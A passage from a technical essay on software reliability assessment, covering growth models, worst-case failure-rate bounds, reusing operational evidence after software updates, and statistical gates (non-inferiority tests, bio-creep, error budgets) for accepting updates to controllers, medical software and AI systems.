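One way to do this is to go back through the record and use each model to predict the next failure from only the data before it. A model fitted to the first 49 failures gives a probability distribution for the wait until the fiftieth. Let $u$ be the probability this distribution assigns to a wait no longer than the actual one. If the model predicted an exponential wait with a mean of 200 hours and the failure came after 20, then $u=1-e^{-20/200}=0.095$. Over many failures, a good model's values of $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are small, failures are coming sooner than the model predicts.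 For example, if a model always predicts a mean of 200 hours when the true mean is 100, 75% of its values will be below one half.

The plot of these values is the *u-plot*, one of several techniques described in *Software reliability prediction* (Brocklehurst, 1995). The analyst can also use it to recalibrate a model, by adjusting the next prediction for the error in the previous ones. A second technique compares two models. After each failure, the analyst divides the probability density that one model gave to the observed wait by the density that the other gave it, and multiplies the ratio into a running product. For the 20-hour wait, the ratio favors a model with a mean of 100 hours over one with a mean of 200 by a factor of 1.8. A journal article by Brocklehurst and others applied both techniques to three sets of real failure data.

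These checks are worth doing, but they mostly test predictions one failure ahead. All three models in the table predict that the next unwanted shutdown will come in roughly 200 hours, so they could all do well on the check and still give very different predictions for the next 90,000 hours.

### Rare faults and diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini also published an example from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a growth model estimated a mean time to failure of 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long after nearly twelve times as much testing.

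They explained this by the order in which faults appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. After engineers remove them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

The best-known data on rare faults come from IBM, where Adams modelled how often individual defects caused problems for users (*Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, 1984). Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in some large systems caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of more than 60% for IBM systems, but it may include somewhat more frequent faults.

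Adams asked whether customers should install repairs for problems they haven't had yet. Most of the benefit came from repairing a small number of frequent defects that users found early in the life of the code. For defects found after hundreds of months of use, the typical customer seemed better off waiting for a problem to occur before getting it repaired, because repairs can introduce errors too.

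Repairing a rare fault can add more risk than it removes. Removing a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years on each machine prevents 0.0002 failures per machine a year. If the repair has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure a year, it adds 0.01 failures per machine a year on average, fifty times as many as it prevents. A vendor with 100,000 machines in the field might still want to make the repair, since the old fault causes about 20 failures a year across all of them, but a bad repair would also reach all 100,000 machines.

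### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives an upper bound on the failure rate without fitting a curve. Their method needs only the number of faults at the start, $N$, and the hours of use since then, $T$. It assumes that engineers remove each fault completely the first time it causes a failure.

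Take one fault that causes failures at an unknown rate $\lambda$. The chance that it has not shown itself in $T$ hours, and so is still there, is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Its expected contribution to the present failure rate is therefore

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda T}.$$

This is small if $\lambda$ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure, and it is also small if $\lambda$ is large, because engineers have almost certainly removed the fault by now. To find the worst value in between, set the derivative, $(1-\lambda T)e^{-\lambda T}$, to zero. This gives $\lambda=1/T$, and a contribution of $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Whatever the fault's real rate, it cannot contribute more than this on average. Adding up $N$ faults gives

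$$\lambda(T)\le\frac{N}{eT}.$$

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the bound is about 0.0037 failures per hour, or a mean time between failures of about 272 hours. The system reaches this bound only if all 100 faults have a rate of exactly 0.0001 per hour, and about 37 of them then remain. The Goel-Okumoto curve in the table has 140 faults, and its rate at 10,000 hours is 0.005 failures per hour, close to its bound of 0.0051.

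Real faults usually have a wide range of rates, which makes the true failure rate lower than the general bound. If the rates in the example followed an exponential distribution, the bound would be $N/(4T)$, or 0.0025 per hour. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the failure rate would be about 0.0009 per hour, roughly a quarter of the general bound. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, a later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, derives a less pessimistic bound for rates that follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested they do.

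The bound limits an average over the possible histories of the system, so it is not a 95% confidence limit, and an unlucky system can exceed it. The bound is also proportional to the number of faults, $N$. Developers can estimate $N$ from the size of the program, but if the real number is twice the estimate, the correct bound is also twice as high. The bound also rises when faults are hard to diagnose. If engineers need to see $d$ failures before they can find and remove a fault, it becomes $Nd/(eT)$, which is 0.011 per hour in the example if $d$ is 3.

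Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure data. For the Tropico-R, a Brazilian telephone switch, they assumed 175 faults, 50% more than had been found. The observed mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the bound, but it dropped after operators installed switches at new sites, where different uses could activate different faults. In two older data sets, the mean time to failure was sometimes below the bound, probably because the way people used the software kept changing. The general agreement is encouraging, but the fault counts were based on faults that people had already found, and a forecaster has to estimate $N$ before that.

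### Updates that bring new faults

The calculation so far gives every fault $T$ hours in which to show itself. A fault that an update introduces at time $t_k$ has had only $T-t_k$ hours, so the most it can contribute is $1/[e(T-t_k)]$. If update $k$ brings in $n_k$ faults, the bound for the whole system is

$$\lambda(T)\le\frac{N}{eT}+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{e\,(T-t_k)}.$$

Bishop and Bloomfield argued that one bad repair or upgrade makes little difference in the long run, because $T-t_k$ eventually becomes nearly the same as $T$. This is right if the changes stop, but if they continue, there is always some new fault for which $T-t_k$ is still small.

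Suppose the controller starts with one fault and gains another every 100 hours, until it has received 100 faults in 10,000 hours. Just before the next update, the bound is

$$\frac1e\left(\frac1{100}+\frac1{200}+\dots+\frac1{10{,}000}\right)\approx0.019\text{ per hour}.$$

This is five times the bound for 100 faults present from the start. The newest fault alone contributes 0.0037, as much as all 100 faults together in the earlier calculation. One hour after an update, the bound for its new fault is 0.37 failures per hour, and at the moment of release there is no bound.

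A repair introduced a new fault in PODS, an experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield used as one of their tests. Researchers ran three different versions of a program side by side on the same inputs and repaired the faults that made the outputs disagree. Most of the times to failure were longer than the bound required, but the one caused by the new fault was far shorter.

The manufacturer can give new faults a chance to cause failures before release by running each candidate version on realistic demands. To limit one new fault's expected contribution to the failure rate to 0.0001 per hour, it needs about 3,700 hours of this testing for every update. A long record from earlier versions doesn't reduce the hours needed, because those versions didn't contain the new fault.

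If engineers remove every fault after its first failure, each fault can cause at most one failure, so the expected number of failures over the system's life is at most the expected number of faults ever introduced. When this number is well below one, it also limits the cumulative failure probability. But if each of 1,000 updates has a 0.1% chance of adding a fault, the expected number is already one. The manufacturer would also need separate evidence for the 0.1% figure.

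### Why a good trend does not limit the next update

Most growth models either assume that repairs are perfect or average the bad ones into the trend. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this for safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way they saw to be confident that a repair hadn't introduced a fault was to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure from it, which again means testing the present version.

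Suppose each of the controller's updates has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes an unwanted shutdown every hour. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 updates introduces it, so the system could improve smoothly over 100 updates despite this danger. If update 101 does introduce the fault, the failure rate jumps from 0.005 to 1.005 per hour, about 200 times as high. Even if the updates are alike and independent, 100 updates without such a fault show with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 3% per update, and we can't tell from them how bad the fault would be.

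Updates may differ in kind, and a model fitted to small repairs has no data on a rewrite by a new team. The use of the system also changes. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test a system in the cold, repair several faults, and then test it in the heat. Its measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults than before. Adding functions during development can have the same effect if the new parts cause more failures than the repairs prevent.

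The opposite mistake, taking easier operating conditions for better software, is more dangerous. If the furnaces happen to run more steadily this year, unwanted shutdowns will become rarer even if the software is no better, and a growth model will treat the drop as a result of the engineers' repairs.

### What American defence programmes found

Growth models have long been used in American weapons programmes, where developers commonly test a system, repair what fails and test it again. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full-rate production. The panel traced the shortfalls largely to poor reliability at the start of testing and recommended putting more effort into the original design, as commercial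 companies do. The models were therefore not the main cause of the shortfalls, though they evidently didn't prevent them.

The National Research Council's panel accepted growth models for planning how much testing a programme needs, provided that the assumed rate of improvement is plausible for similar systems. One typical plan in its chapter aims for 90 hours between failures at the end of development, to meet a requirement of 65. The plan allows for a 10% drop, to 81 hours, in operational testing, because realistic use can reveal failures that developers didn't see. The margin between 81 and 65 hours makes the final test more likely to show that the system meets the requirement.

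The panel thought that the models often only fit a curve when used to track progress during development, and doubted that they were clearly better than ordinary regression. Some methods also lower the estimated failure rate to account for repairs that nobody has tested yet. If an expert judges that a repair will cut the rate of a failure mode by 80%, from 0.001 per hour, the model uses a rate of 0.0002. The panel warned that such a judgement can't credibly show that a system meets its requirement when the shortfall is large.

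The panel was most sceptical about forecasts. It did not support using the models to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show the models failing "past the very near future". It made an exception for systems far below their target, where a growth model may be able to show that more rounds of repair have little chance of closing the gap without a major redesign.

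For software, the National Research Council considered the models of "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because repairs introduce new defects. It preferred models that use measurements of the code, such as how many lines developers have recently changed. These models are attractive for frequently updated systems because the size of an update is known before anything fails. However, a software standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from such development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. Code measurements may help a manufacturer decide which updates to test hardest, which is much less demanding than calculating a failure probability from them.

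### Automated vehicles and systems that learn

Road tests of automated vehicles produce a record that looks suitable for a growth model. During these tests, a human driver sometimes takes over from the software, which developers call a *disengagement*. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and developers update the software as they learn from them. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include accidents and disengagements in their review of how machine-learning components perform in practice.

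The rate of disengagements can fall without the car becoming safer, though. A car might need a takeover every 1,000 miles on motorways and every 100 miles in cities. If it drives half its miles in each, it averages 182 miles between takeovers. If the company then moves its tests so that 90% of the miles are on motorways, the average rises to 526 miles with the same software. Drivers may also become more willing to let the car drive without intervening, which lowers the count. Analysts can correct for the first problem by fitting a separate trend to each type of road, but correcting for the second requires some independent judgement of whether each takeover was necessary.

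A growth model fitted to disengagements can help a developer plan tests by estimating how many to expect next month. Even a correct trend in disengagements can't be treated as the trend in fatal crashes, because the most frequent causes of disengagements may have little to do with the rare situations that kill people. At one death per 100 million miles, there are too few deaths to fit a separate curve.

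Machine learning also weakens Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. The assumption is often reasonable when an engineer corrects ten lines of code, but retraining can change a model's response to inputs unrelated to the failure that prompted it. Suppose a vision system misreads 100 kinds of scene, and retraining corrects 20 of them but causes errors on 10 others. The total falls to 90, as it would if retraining had fixed ten faults and added none, but the system now has 10 new faults that have had no time in use. The developer has to compare the old and new versions scene by scene to find them.

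## Reusing evidence from the old version after a change

Suppose the furnace controller now in use has met 30,000 demands without a failure, and engineers then change ten lines of it. An assessor can discard the old record and test the candidate from zero, count the 30,000 demands as if the candidate had met them, or give them partial weight. Starting again is slow, since at 100 demands a month the plants took 25 years to produce that record. Counting everything is risky because none of those demands tested the ten new lines. Partial weight is a compromise, but the assessor has to choose the weight and justify it.

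### What safety standards accept

Engineers call a system *proven in use* when their case for it rests on a long record of good service. As Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard IEC 61508 accepts such a record only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think this rule is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still evidence, though somewhat less relevant than before the change.

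The strict rule is most burdensome for systems that change often. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that repeating a large test campaign for every new version of an automated vehicle seems unaffordable. Repeating the tests would also achieve little if the old version had driven safely for many vehicle-years, because any testing before release would be small by comparison.

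Other rules let a manufacturer support a new system by comparing it with an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the one it replaces. Both rest on the belief that the new system is *no worse than the existing system*. People in many industries reason this way, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this belief (*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, 2020).

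### A joint prior for both versions

Littlewood, Salako and their co-authors worked out what follows if an assessor does give a number. Let $p_A$ be the failure probability of the old version and $p_B$ that of the new one. The assessor knows neither exactly, so their beliefs form a *joint prior*, a probability distribution over pairs of values. The "no worse" belief is a single statement about it:

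$$P(p_B\le p_A)=\varphi.$$

With $\varphi=0.9$, the assessor is 90% confident that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Many joint priors fit this belief, and the method finds the one that gives the worst result after the tests, as conservative Bayesian inference does for one version.

Suppose the assessor knows that the old version's failure probability, $p_A$, is exactly 0.001. In the worst case, there is a 0.9 probability that the new version is exactly as good as the old one and a 0.1 probability that it fails on every demand. Its expected failure probability is then $0.9\times0.001+0.1\times1=0.1009$, about a hundred times that of the old version. If the assessor also has a 1% doubt that $p_A$ is as low as 0.001, the new version's expected failure probability rises to 0.111.

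A few tests remove most of this pessimism, because a version that fails every time can't pass one. After 10 tests without a failure, the worst expected failure probability is 0.005, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104. More tests can't bring it below 0.001, because the worst prior gives 89% probability to both versions failing at exactly that rate, and nothing the assessor has stated rules this out.

To get below this floor, the assessor needs some confidence that the old version's failure probability is much lower than 0.001. If they are 50% confident that the old version has no faults, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, then both versions are faultless with probability at least $0.5+0.9-1=0.4$. The worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 tests without a failure is then 0.000037. Confidence of 10% or less that the old version is faultless would not help, because the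 old version could be faultless only in the 10% of cases where the new version is worse.

An assessor who is certain that a new version is no worse than the old one can still underestimate its risk by reusing their beliefs about the old version's failure probability as the prior for the new one. This prior is the worst case before any tests, but not after the new version passes a long series of them. In an example where both versions start with an expected failure probability of about 0.001, the reused prior gives 0.000009 after 100,000 tests without a failure, while the true worst case is 0.000026, almost three times as high. The results differ because the new version may improve on a bad old one by just enough to pass the tests. Such a mediocre version survives a long test more often than a bad one would, and the reused prior leaves out this possibility.

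### When a longer record lowers confidence

Assessors usually want to know how confident they can be that the new version meets a limit, and this is the quantity that Salako and colleagues bounded. Take the controller's limit of 0.0001 again, with an assessor who is 75% confident that each version meets the developers' goal of 0.00001 and has $\varphi=0.9$. If the old version has met $n_A$ demands and the new one $n_B$, all without failure, the formula for the lowest possible confidence is

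$$\frac{0.65\,(1-0.00001)^{n_A+n_B}}{0.65\,(1-0.00001)^{n_A+n_B}+0.15\,(1-0.0001)^{n_A+n_B}+0.10\,(1-0.0001)^{n_B}}.$$

Each term comes from one part of the worst prior. With probability 0.65 both versions exactly meet the goal, and with probability 0.15 both are just over the limit. With probability 0.10 the old version is perfect and the new one is just over the limit. With the remaining probability of 0.10, the old version fails on every demand and the new one meets the goal, but a single success by the old version rules this case out.

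The table shows the result when the new version has passed 10,000 tests.

| Old demands without a failure | Lowest confidence that the new version meets the limit |
|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 88.1% |
| 1 | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 90.3% |
| 26,000 | 91.7% |
| 100,000 | 85.5% |
| 300,000 | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.1% |

The old record helps most at 26,000 demands, where it replaces about 4,500 new tests. Reaching the same 91.7% confidence from new tests alone would take about 14,500. Beyond 26,000, further failure-free demands on the old version make the assessor less confident in the new one. The last term of the formula doesn't shrink as $n_A$ grows, because a perfect old version never fails. A very long record therefore shifts probability towards the one case in which the old version is perfect and the new one isn't good enough.

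Salako and colleagues point out that nothing the assessor has stated excludes a prior in which an excellent old version implies an inadequate new one, though they expect readers to object to such a prior. An assessor who is 90% confident, before looking at the record, that the new version is no worse has not said how the remaining 10% is distributed.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove the effect by requiring a stronger belief, which they call *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must be 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, *whatever the old one's failure probability turns out to be*. A perfect record for the old version then no longer counts against the new one, and confidence rises steadily with $n_A$. In the controller example, it approaches 95.7% after the same 10,000 new tests and 90% with no new tests.

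Whether an assessor can hold this stronger belief depends on the kind of change. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to the old system, the new one should fail only on demands where the old one would also fail, so the argument works however good the old system was. If a second team instead rebuilds the system with better methods, the replacement may well be worse than an old system with an outstanding record. That old system may be an unusually good product of the old methods, even if statistics show that the new methods usually produce better systems.

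Like the zero-failure formula, all these formulas assume that demands are independent.

### From past safety to the next period of use

An assessor can also use a record of safe operation to support a smaller claim, about a limited amount of future operation. An assessor who is already 90% confident that an automated vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver still needs 69 million fatality-free miles, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) instead ask how much further the vehicles can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable level. They call this distance the *confidence horizon*. Safe driving on a small scale extends the horizon and justifies more driving, which extends it again if it is also safe.

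The same idea works for the controller. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that it has no faults and has no other beliefs. After $n$ demands without a failure, the lowest chance that the next $m$ also succeed is the smallest value, over all $x$ between 0 and 1, of

$$\frac{0.9+0.1\,(1-x)^{n+m}}{0.9+0.1\,(1-x)^n}.$$

After 30,000 demands without a failure, the assessor can be 99% sure that about the next 8,800 will also be free of failures. Under the uniform prior the number was about 300, so most of the difference comes from the belief in faultlessness. At 100 demands a month, 8,800 demands take over seven years, or half as long if the manufacturer doubles the number of plants.

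This horizon applies to only one version. Suppose the manufacturer installs an update, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no worse than the old version. The guaranteed chance of success on the next demand is then only about 90%, because the new version might always fail. A short test raises that chance quickly, but restoring a horizon of thousands of demands takes a long record or a better argument for the update.

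### A worked example from Warwick

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) of the University of Warwick criticise current practice for reusing either all old evidence or none of it. They apply the method to an automated vehicle that drives in the same city in winter and in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as a reason to be 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure probability per scenario is at most 0.0001. They want to support the claim that this probability is at most 0.001 in summer.

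With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence is 0.844. It rises to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios and then levels off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones. That is a fairly poor ratio, at more than eight winter scenarios for each summer one, but a company that already has the winter record needs no extra driving to benefit from it.

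The 0.899 is probably too high to be the worst case. The paper omits the proof and refers to earlier papers, including the one by Salako and colleagues. With the same inputs, the Salako formula gives 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. A prior that gives a confidence of 0.847 satisfies all the stated beliefs, so the guaranteed confidence can't be higher. The exchange rate is similar, at about 160 summer scenarios.

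The vehicle's software stays the same throughout the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao leave software updates to future work. For a software update, the assessor would have no weather statistics to support the 90%.

### How the belief decays over many updates

So far there has been one change. Suppose an assessor judges every update separately and is 90% confident each time that the new version is no worse than the one before it. The fifth version is certainly no worse than the first if all four judgements are right. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most $4\times0.1$, so the guaranteed confidence is 0.6. If the judgements are independent, it is $0.9^4$, or 0.656. One more update brings these down to 0.5 and 0.59. In general, after $K$ updates the guaranteed confidence is

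$$1-K(1-\varphi),$$

or zero once this becomes negative.

| Updates since the first version | $\varphi=0.9$, guaranteed | $\varphi=0.9$, independent | $\varphi=0.99$, guaranteed | $\varphi=0.99$, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.37 |

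A guaranteed confidence of zero doesn't mean that the latest version is worse than the first. One bad update may do less harm than the others do good. The judgements may also be wrong together. If the assessor's only possible mistake is one false assumption behind every judgement, all of them are right with probability 0.9, however many there are. But an assessor who states only the separate 90% figures can't claim that either of these holds. To be 95% confident that the version after 100 updates is no worse than the first, they need a $\varphi$ of about 0.9995 at every update, whether or not the judgements are independent.

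The assessor can avoid the chain by comparing the latest version directly with the first. This replaces a hundred judgements with one, but that one must cover all hundred changes, and the two versions may have little left in common. The assessor can also restart the chain from a version that has been in use long enough to build its own record, but no version stays in use that long if the manufacturer updates every month.

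### What could justify a high $\varphi$

The easiest case is probably a small change whose effects engineers can trace. For example, if they can show that ten changed lines run only when a particular sensor is disconnected, the new version behaves as before on every other demand. Littlewood and colleagues also mention program analysis that checks a great many paths through the old and new code and bounds the reliability of each version. Even then, they would not assume $\varphi=1$, because the analysis tools can have faults too.

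Even when the analysis correctly shows that a new component meets its specification more reliably than the old one, the whole system can get worse if the specification misdescribes what the rest of the system needs. A similar problem can arise when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

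For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest $\varphi=0.5$ as a cautious value, since programmers improve a system more often than they damage it. To justify a higher value, the assessor needs a record of how often similar changes, made under a similar approval process, made things worse. By the zero-failure formula, supporting $\varphi=0.9$ with 95% confidence requires 29 earlier judgements that all proved right. Supporting $\varphi=0.99$ requires 299, and supporting the 0.9995 needed for a hundred updates requires about 6,000.

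It is also hard to know whether a judgement was right. Suppose an update raises the controller's failure probability per demand from 0.00001 to 0.00005. In a month of 100 demands, the worse version still has a 99.5% chance of no failure, in which case the manufacturer would count the update as a success. A record of such successes can show that updates are rarely disastrous, but it is very weak evidence that they leave a highly reliable system as reliable as before.

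Reusing evidence is harder still for retrained models, because engineers can't identify the demands that the update doesn't affect. Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines the mature verification methods that exist for conventional software, which removes another source of support for $\varphi$. Bloomfield and colleagues give a template for arguing that a change to a learning-based system is acceptable. The template breaks this into three claims, that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers will implement and deploy it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound, and lists reasons for doubting each. This helps find gaps in an argument, but they regard converting such doubts into a numerical confidence as an open research topic.

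The stronger belief, that the new version is no worse however good the old one was, is especially doubtful for retraining. Suppose retraining halves a model's existing failures but creates new ones with a total probability of 0.0001. A model with a failure probability of 0.001 improves to 0.0006, but one that starts at 0.00001 ends up at 0.000105, about ten times worse. Because a better old version leaves less to gain and more to lose, the prior that looked absurd earlier, with an excellent old version and an inadequate new one, is a reasonable worry here.

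The manufacturer could avoid this problem by running the old and retrained models together and closing the valve if either one signals a shutdown. Unless the models are connected incorrectly, the pair can miss a dangerous surge only if the old model also misses it, which supports a high $\varphi$ for missed shutdowns. However, unwanted shutdowns can only become more frequent, and the controller would have to run eleven models to keep the same guarantee through ten updates.

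## Deciding whether to accept each update

A manufacturer that can't justify a high $\varphi$ has to rely on its gate. The gate could require every candidate to meet a fixed limit, such as one missed surge in 10,000 demands, but most gates compare the candidate with the incumbent on an outcome common enough to measure quickly. For the furnace controller, this could be the share of harmless pressure fluctuations in which it correctly leaves the valve open. We call this share the *score* and suppose the incumbent scores 90%.

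The simplest gate runs both versions on the same sample and accepts the candidate if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this as the near-universal rule for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates that if the two versions are equally good and the results vary by chance, the candidate scores higher with probability $(1-\pi)/2$, where $\pi$ is the chance of a tie. With a 10% chance of a tie, the gate accepts about 45 of every 100 such candidates. A stricter variant splits the sample in two and requires the candidate to score no lower on either half and higher on at least one, but it can still accept up to a third of candidates that are no better than the current version.

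### Superiority and non-inferiority tests

Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's. A *superiority test* accepts the candidate only if its results would be improbable for any candidate with $\Delta\le0$. A *non-inferiority test* allows a small loss $\varepsilon$, the *margin*, and accepts the candidate if its results would be improbable for any candidate with $\Delta\le-\varepsilon$. The manufacturer needs non-inferiority tests for updates meant to do something other than raise the score, such as fix a security flaw or support a new sensor.

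A poor test makes superiority harder to show and non-inferiority easier. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain that a trial that can't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one will probably not show superiority, but may well show non-inferiority because it finds no difference. If the controller's rig produced only fluctuations too mild to make any version fail, no candidate could pass a superiority test, and nearly all would pass a large enough non-inferiority test. Mixing up the versions during a test has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

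Small losses can add up even if the test never makes a mistake. Suppose the non-inferiority margin is one percentage point and each candidate's true score is just under one point below its incumbent's. Every candidate is non-inferior, so the test correctly accepts them all. After ten updates, the score has fallen from 90% to just over 80%.

Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Beryl and Vach describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials (*Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, 2011). Drug regulators typically want a margin that preserves at least half of the existing drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If three successive drugs each preserve exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the third has an eighth of the original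 effect. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo.

### Bio-creep in medical software

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer repeatedly changing a diagnostic program. They measured the program's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A candidate version was acceptable relative to another version if it lost no more than five points on either measure and improved on at least one.

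One study compared six policies for approving updates. Blind approves every update, and Fixed never replaces the first version. Baseline tests each update against the first version at the 5% level, while Reset tests it at the same level against the most recently approved version. BAC and BABR require an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far, and they also limit the errors across tests.

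In one simulation of 200 rounds, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that worsened alternated, so every two approvals lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows averages over 50 runs. For bad approvals, meaning those unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier, it gives the highest average number in any window of 15 rounds.

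| Policy | Bad approvals, steady decline | Final specificity | Bad approvals, rise and fall | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 15.0 | 71.2% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.9% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.8% | 6.3 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 78.1% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 78.2% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Fixed | 0 | 78.7% | 0 | 69.7% |

When the candidates got steadily worse, Reset approved about nine updates and lost roughly seven points on both measures. Baseline did well in that case but badly when the candidates rose and fell. After the software had improved from 70% to about 80%, Baseline approved a candidate that had fallen back to 75%, because it was still better than the first version.

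BAC and BABR avoided both problems, but they were slower to approve good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated candidates that each improved both measures by four points, average specificity over the 20 rounds was 75.7% under BABR, 77.0% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. All the policies except Fixed ended at about 80%. (The article's text puts the final difference between BABR and Reset at 4%, which doesn't match its own table.)

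BAC is slow because it has a limited allowance for errors, called *alpha-wealth*. Each new test uses some of this allowance, which BAC recovers only when the test leaves the 15-round window. Without this refund, the allowance would run out and later candidates would have almost no chance of approval. With the refund, the limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals applies to each window, so about 2.5 could occur over 200 rounds. BABR also gains alpha-wealth whenever a version proves superior to the previous *benchmark*. Feng and colleagues didn't want to reward every approval, because a manufacturer could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

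These policies also need the ranking of the versions to stay fairly constant. In a simulation where the ranking changed often, BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for leaving the software unchanged. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in performance. They suggested that human experts could review the software every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

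A fixed requirement also protects against bio-creep. The gate that Sun and colleagues designed for AI analysts accepts a version only if the upper confidence bound on its false positive rate stays within the same fixed limit in every simulated scenario, regardless of how the incumbent performs. Successive versions can still get worse, but only up to that limit.

### Dividing an error budget

Even when each candidate is compared with the right version, a useless one can pass by luck. Over 100 independent tests of useless candidates at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

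To keep this chance below some total $\delta$, the manufacturer can run attempt $k$ at a stricter level $\alpha_k$, with the levels adding up to at most $\delta$. By the union bound, the chance of any false acceptance is at most $\delta$. If the manufacturer knows it will make $K$ attempts, it can use $\delta/K$ for each. If it doesn't know the number, it can use the decreasing levels introduced earlier, $\alpha_k=\delta/[k(k+1)]$.

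A stricter level requires more evidence. Suppose the gate compares the two versions on $n$ independent test cases, the difference in score on each case lies between $-1$ and 1, and the candidate's true average gain is $\mu$. Wu and colleagues show that one standard test accepts such a candidate with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

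The table applies this to a total budget of 5% and a candidate that improves the controller's score by five points and has a 90% chance of acceptance.

| Attempt | Equal division over 100 attempts | Test cases needed | Shrinking levels | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 14,600 | 0.025 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 14,600 | 0.00045 | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 14,600 | 0.000005 | 20,100 |
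| 1,000 | budget used up | none allowed | 0.00000005 | 25,200 |

The shrinking levels are looser for the first nine attempts and stricter after that. A test at the ordinary 5% level would need 8,400 cases, and even the thousandth attempt needs only three times as many. The size of the improvement matters far more, because detecting a gain of one point instead of five takes 25 times as many cases at every level. A gate with a budget is therefore practical if test cases are easy to obtain, but if their number is capped, later candidates need larger and larger gains to pass.

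Rejected attempts must count against the budget too. If the manufacturer moved to the next level only after an acceptance, it could test 100 useless candidates at the first level of 0.025. The chance that at least one passes would be 92%, but the records would show only one use of the budget. The same problem arises if engineers abandon a test that is going badly and restart it under the old number. In Wu and colleagues' protocol, the gate reserves $\alpha_k$ before anyone sees a result and never returns it to the budget.

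### Testing by betting

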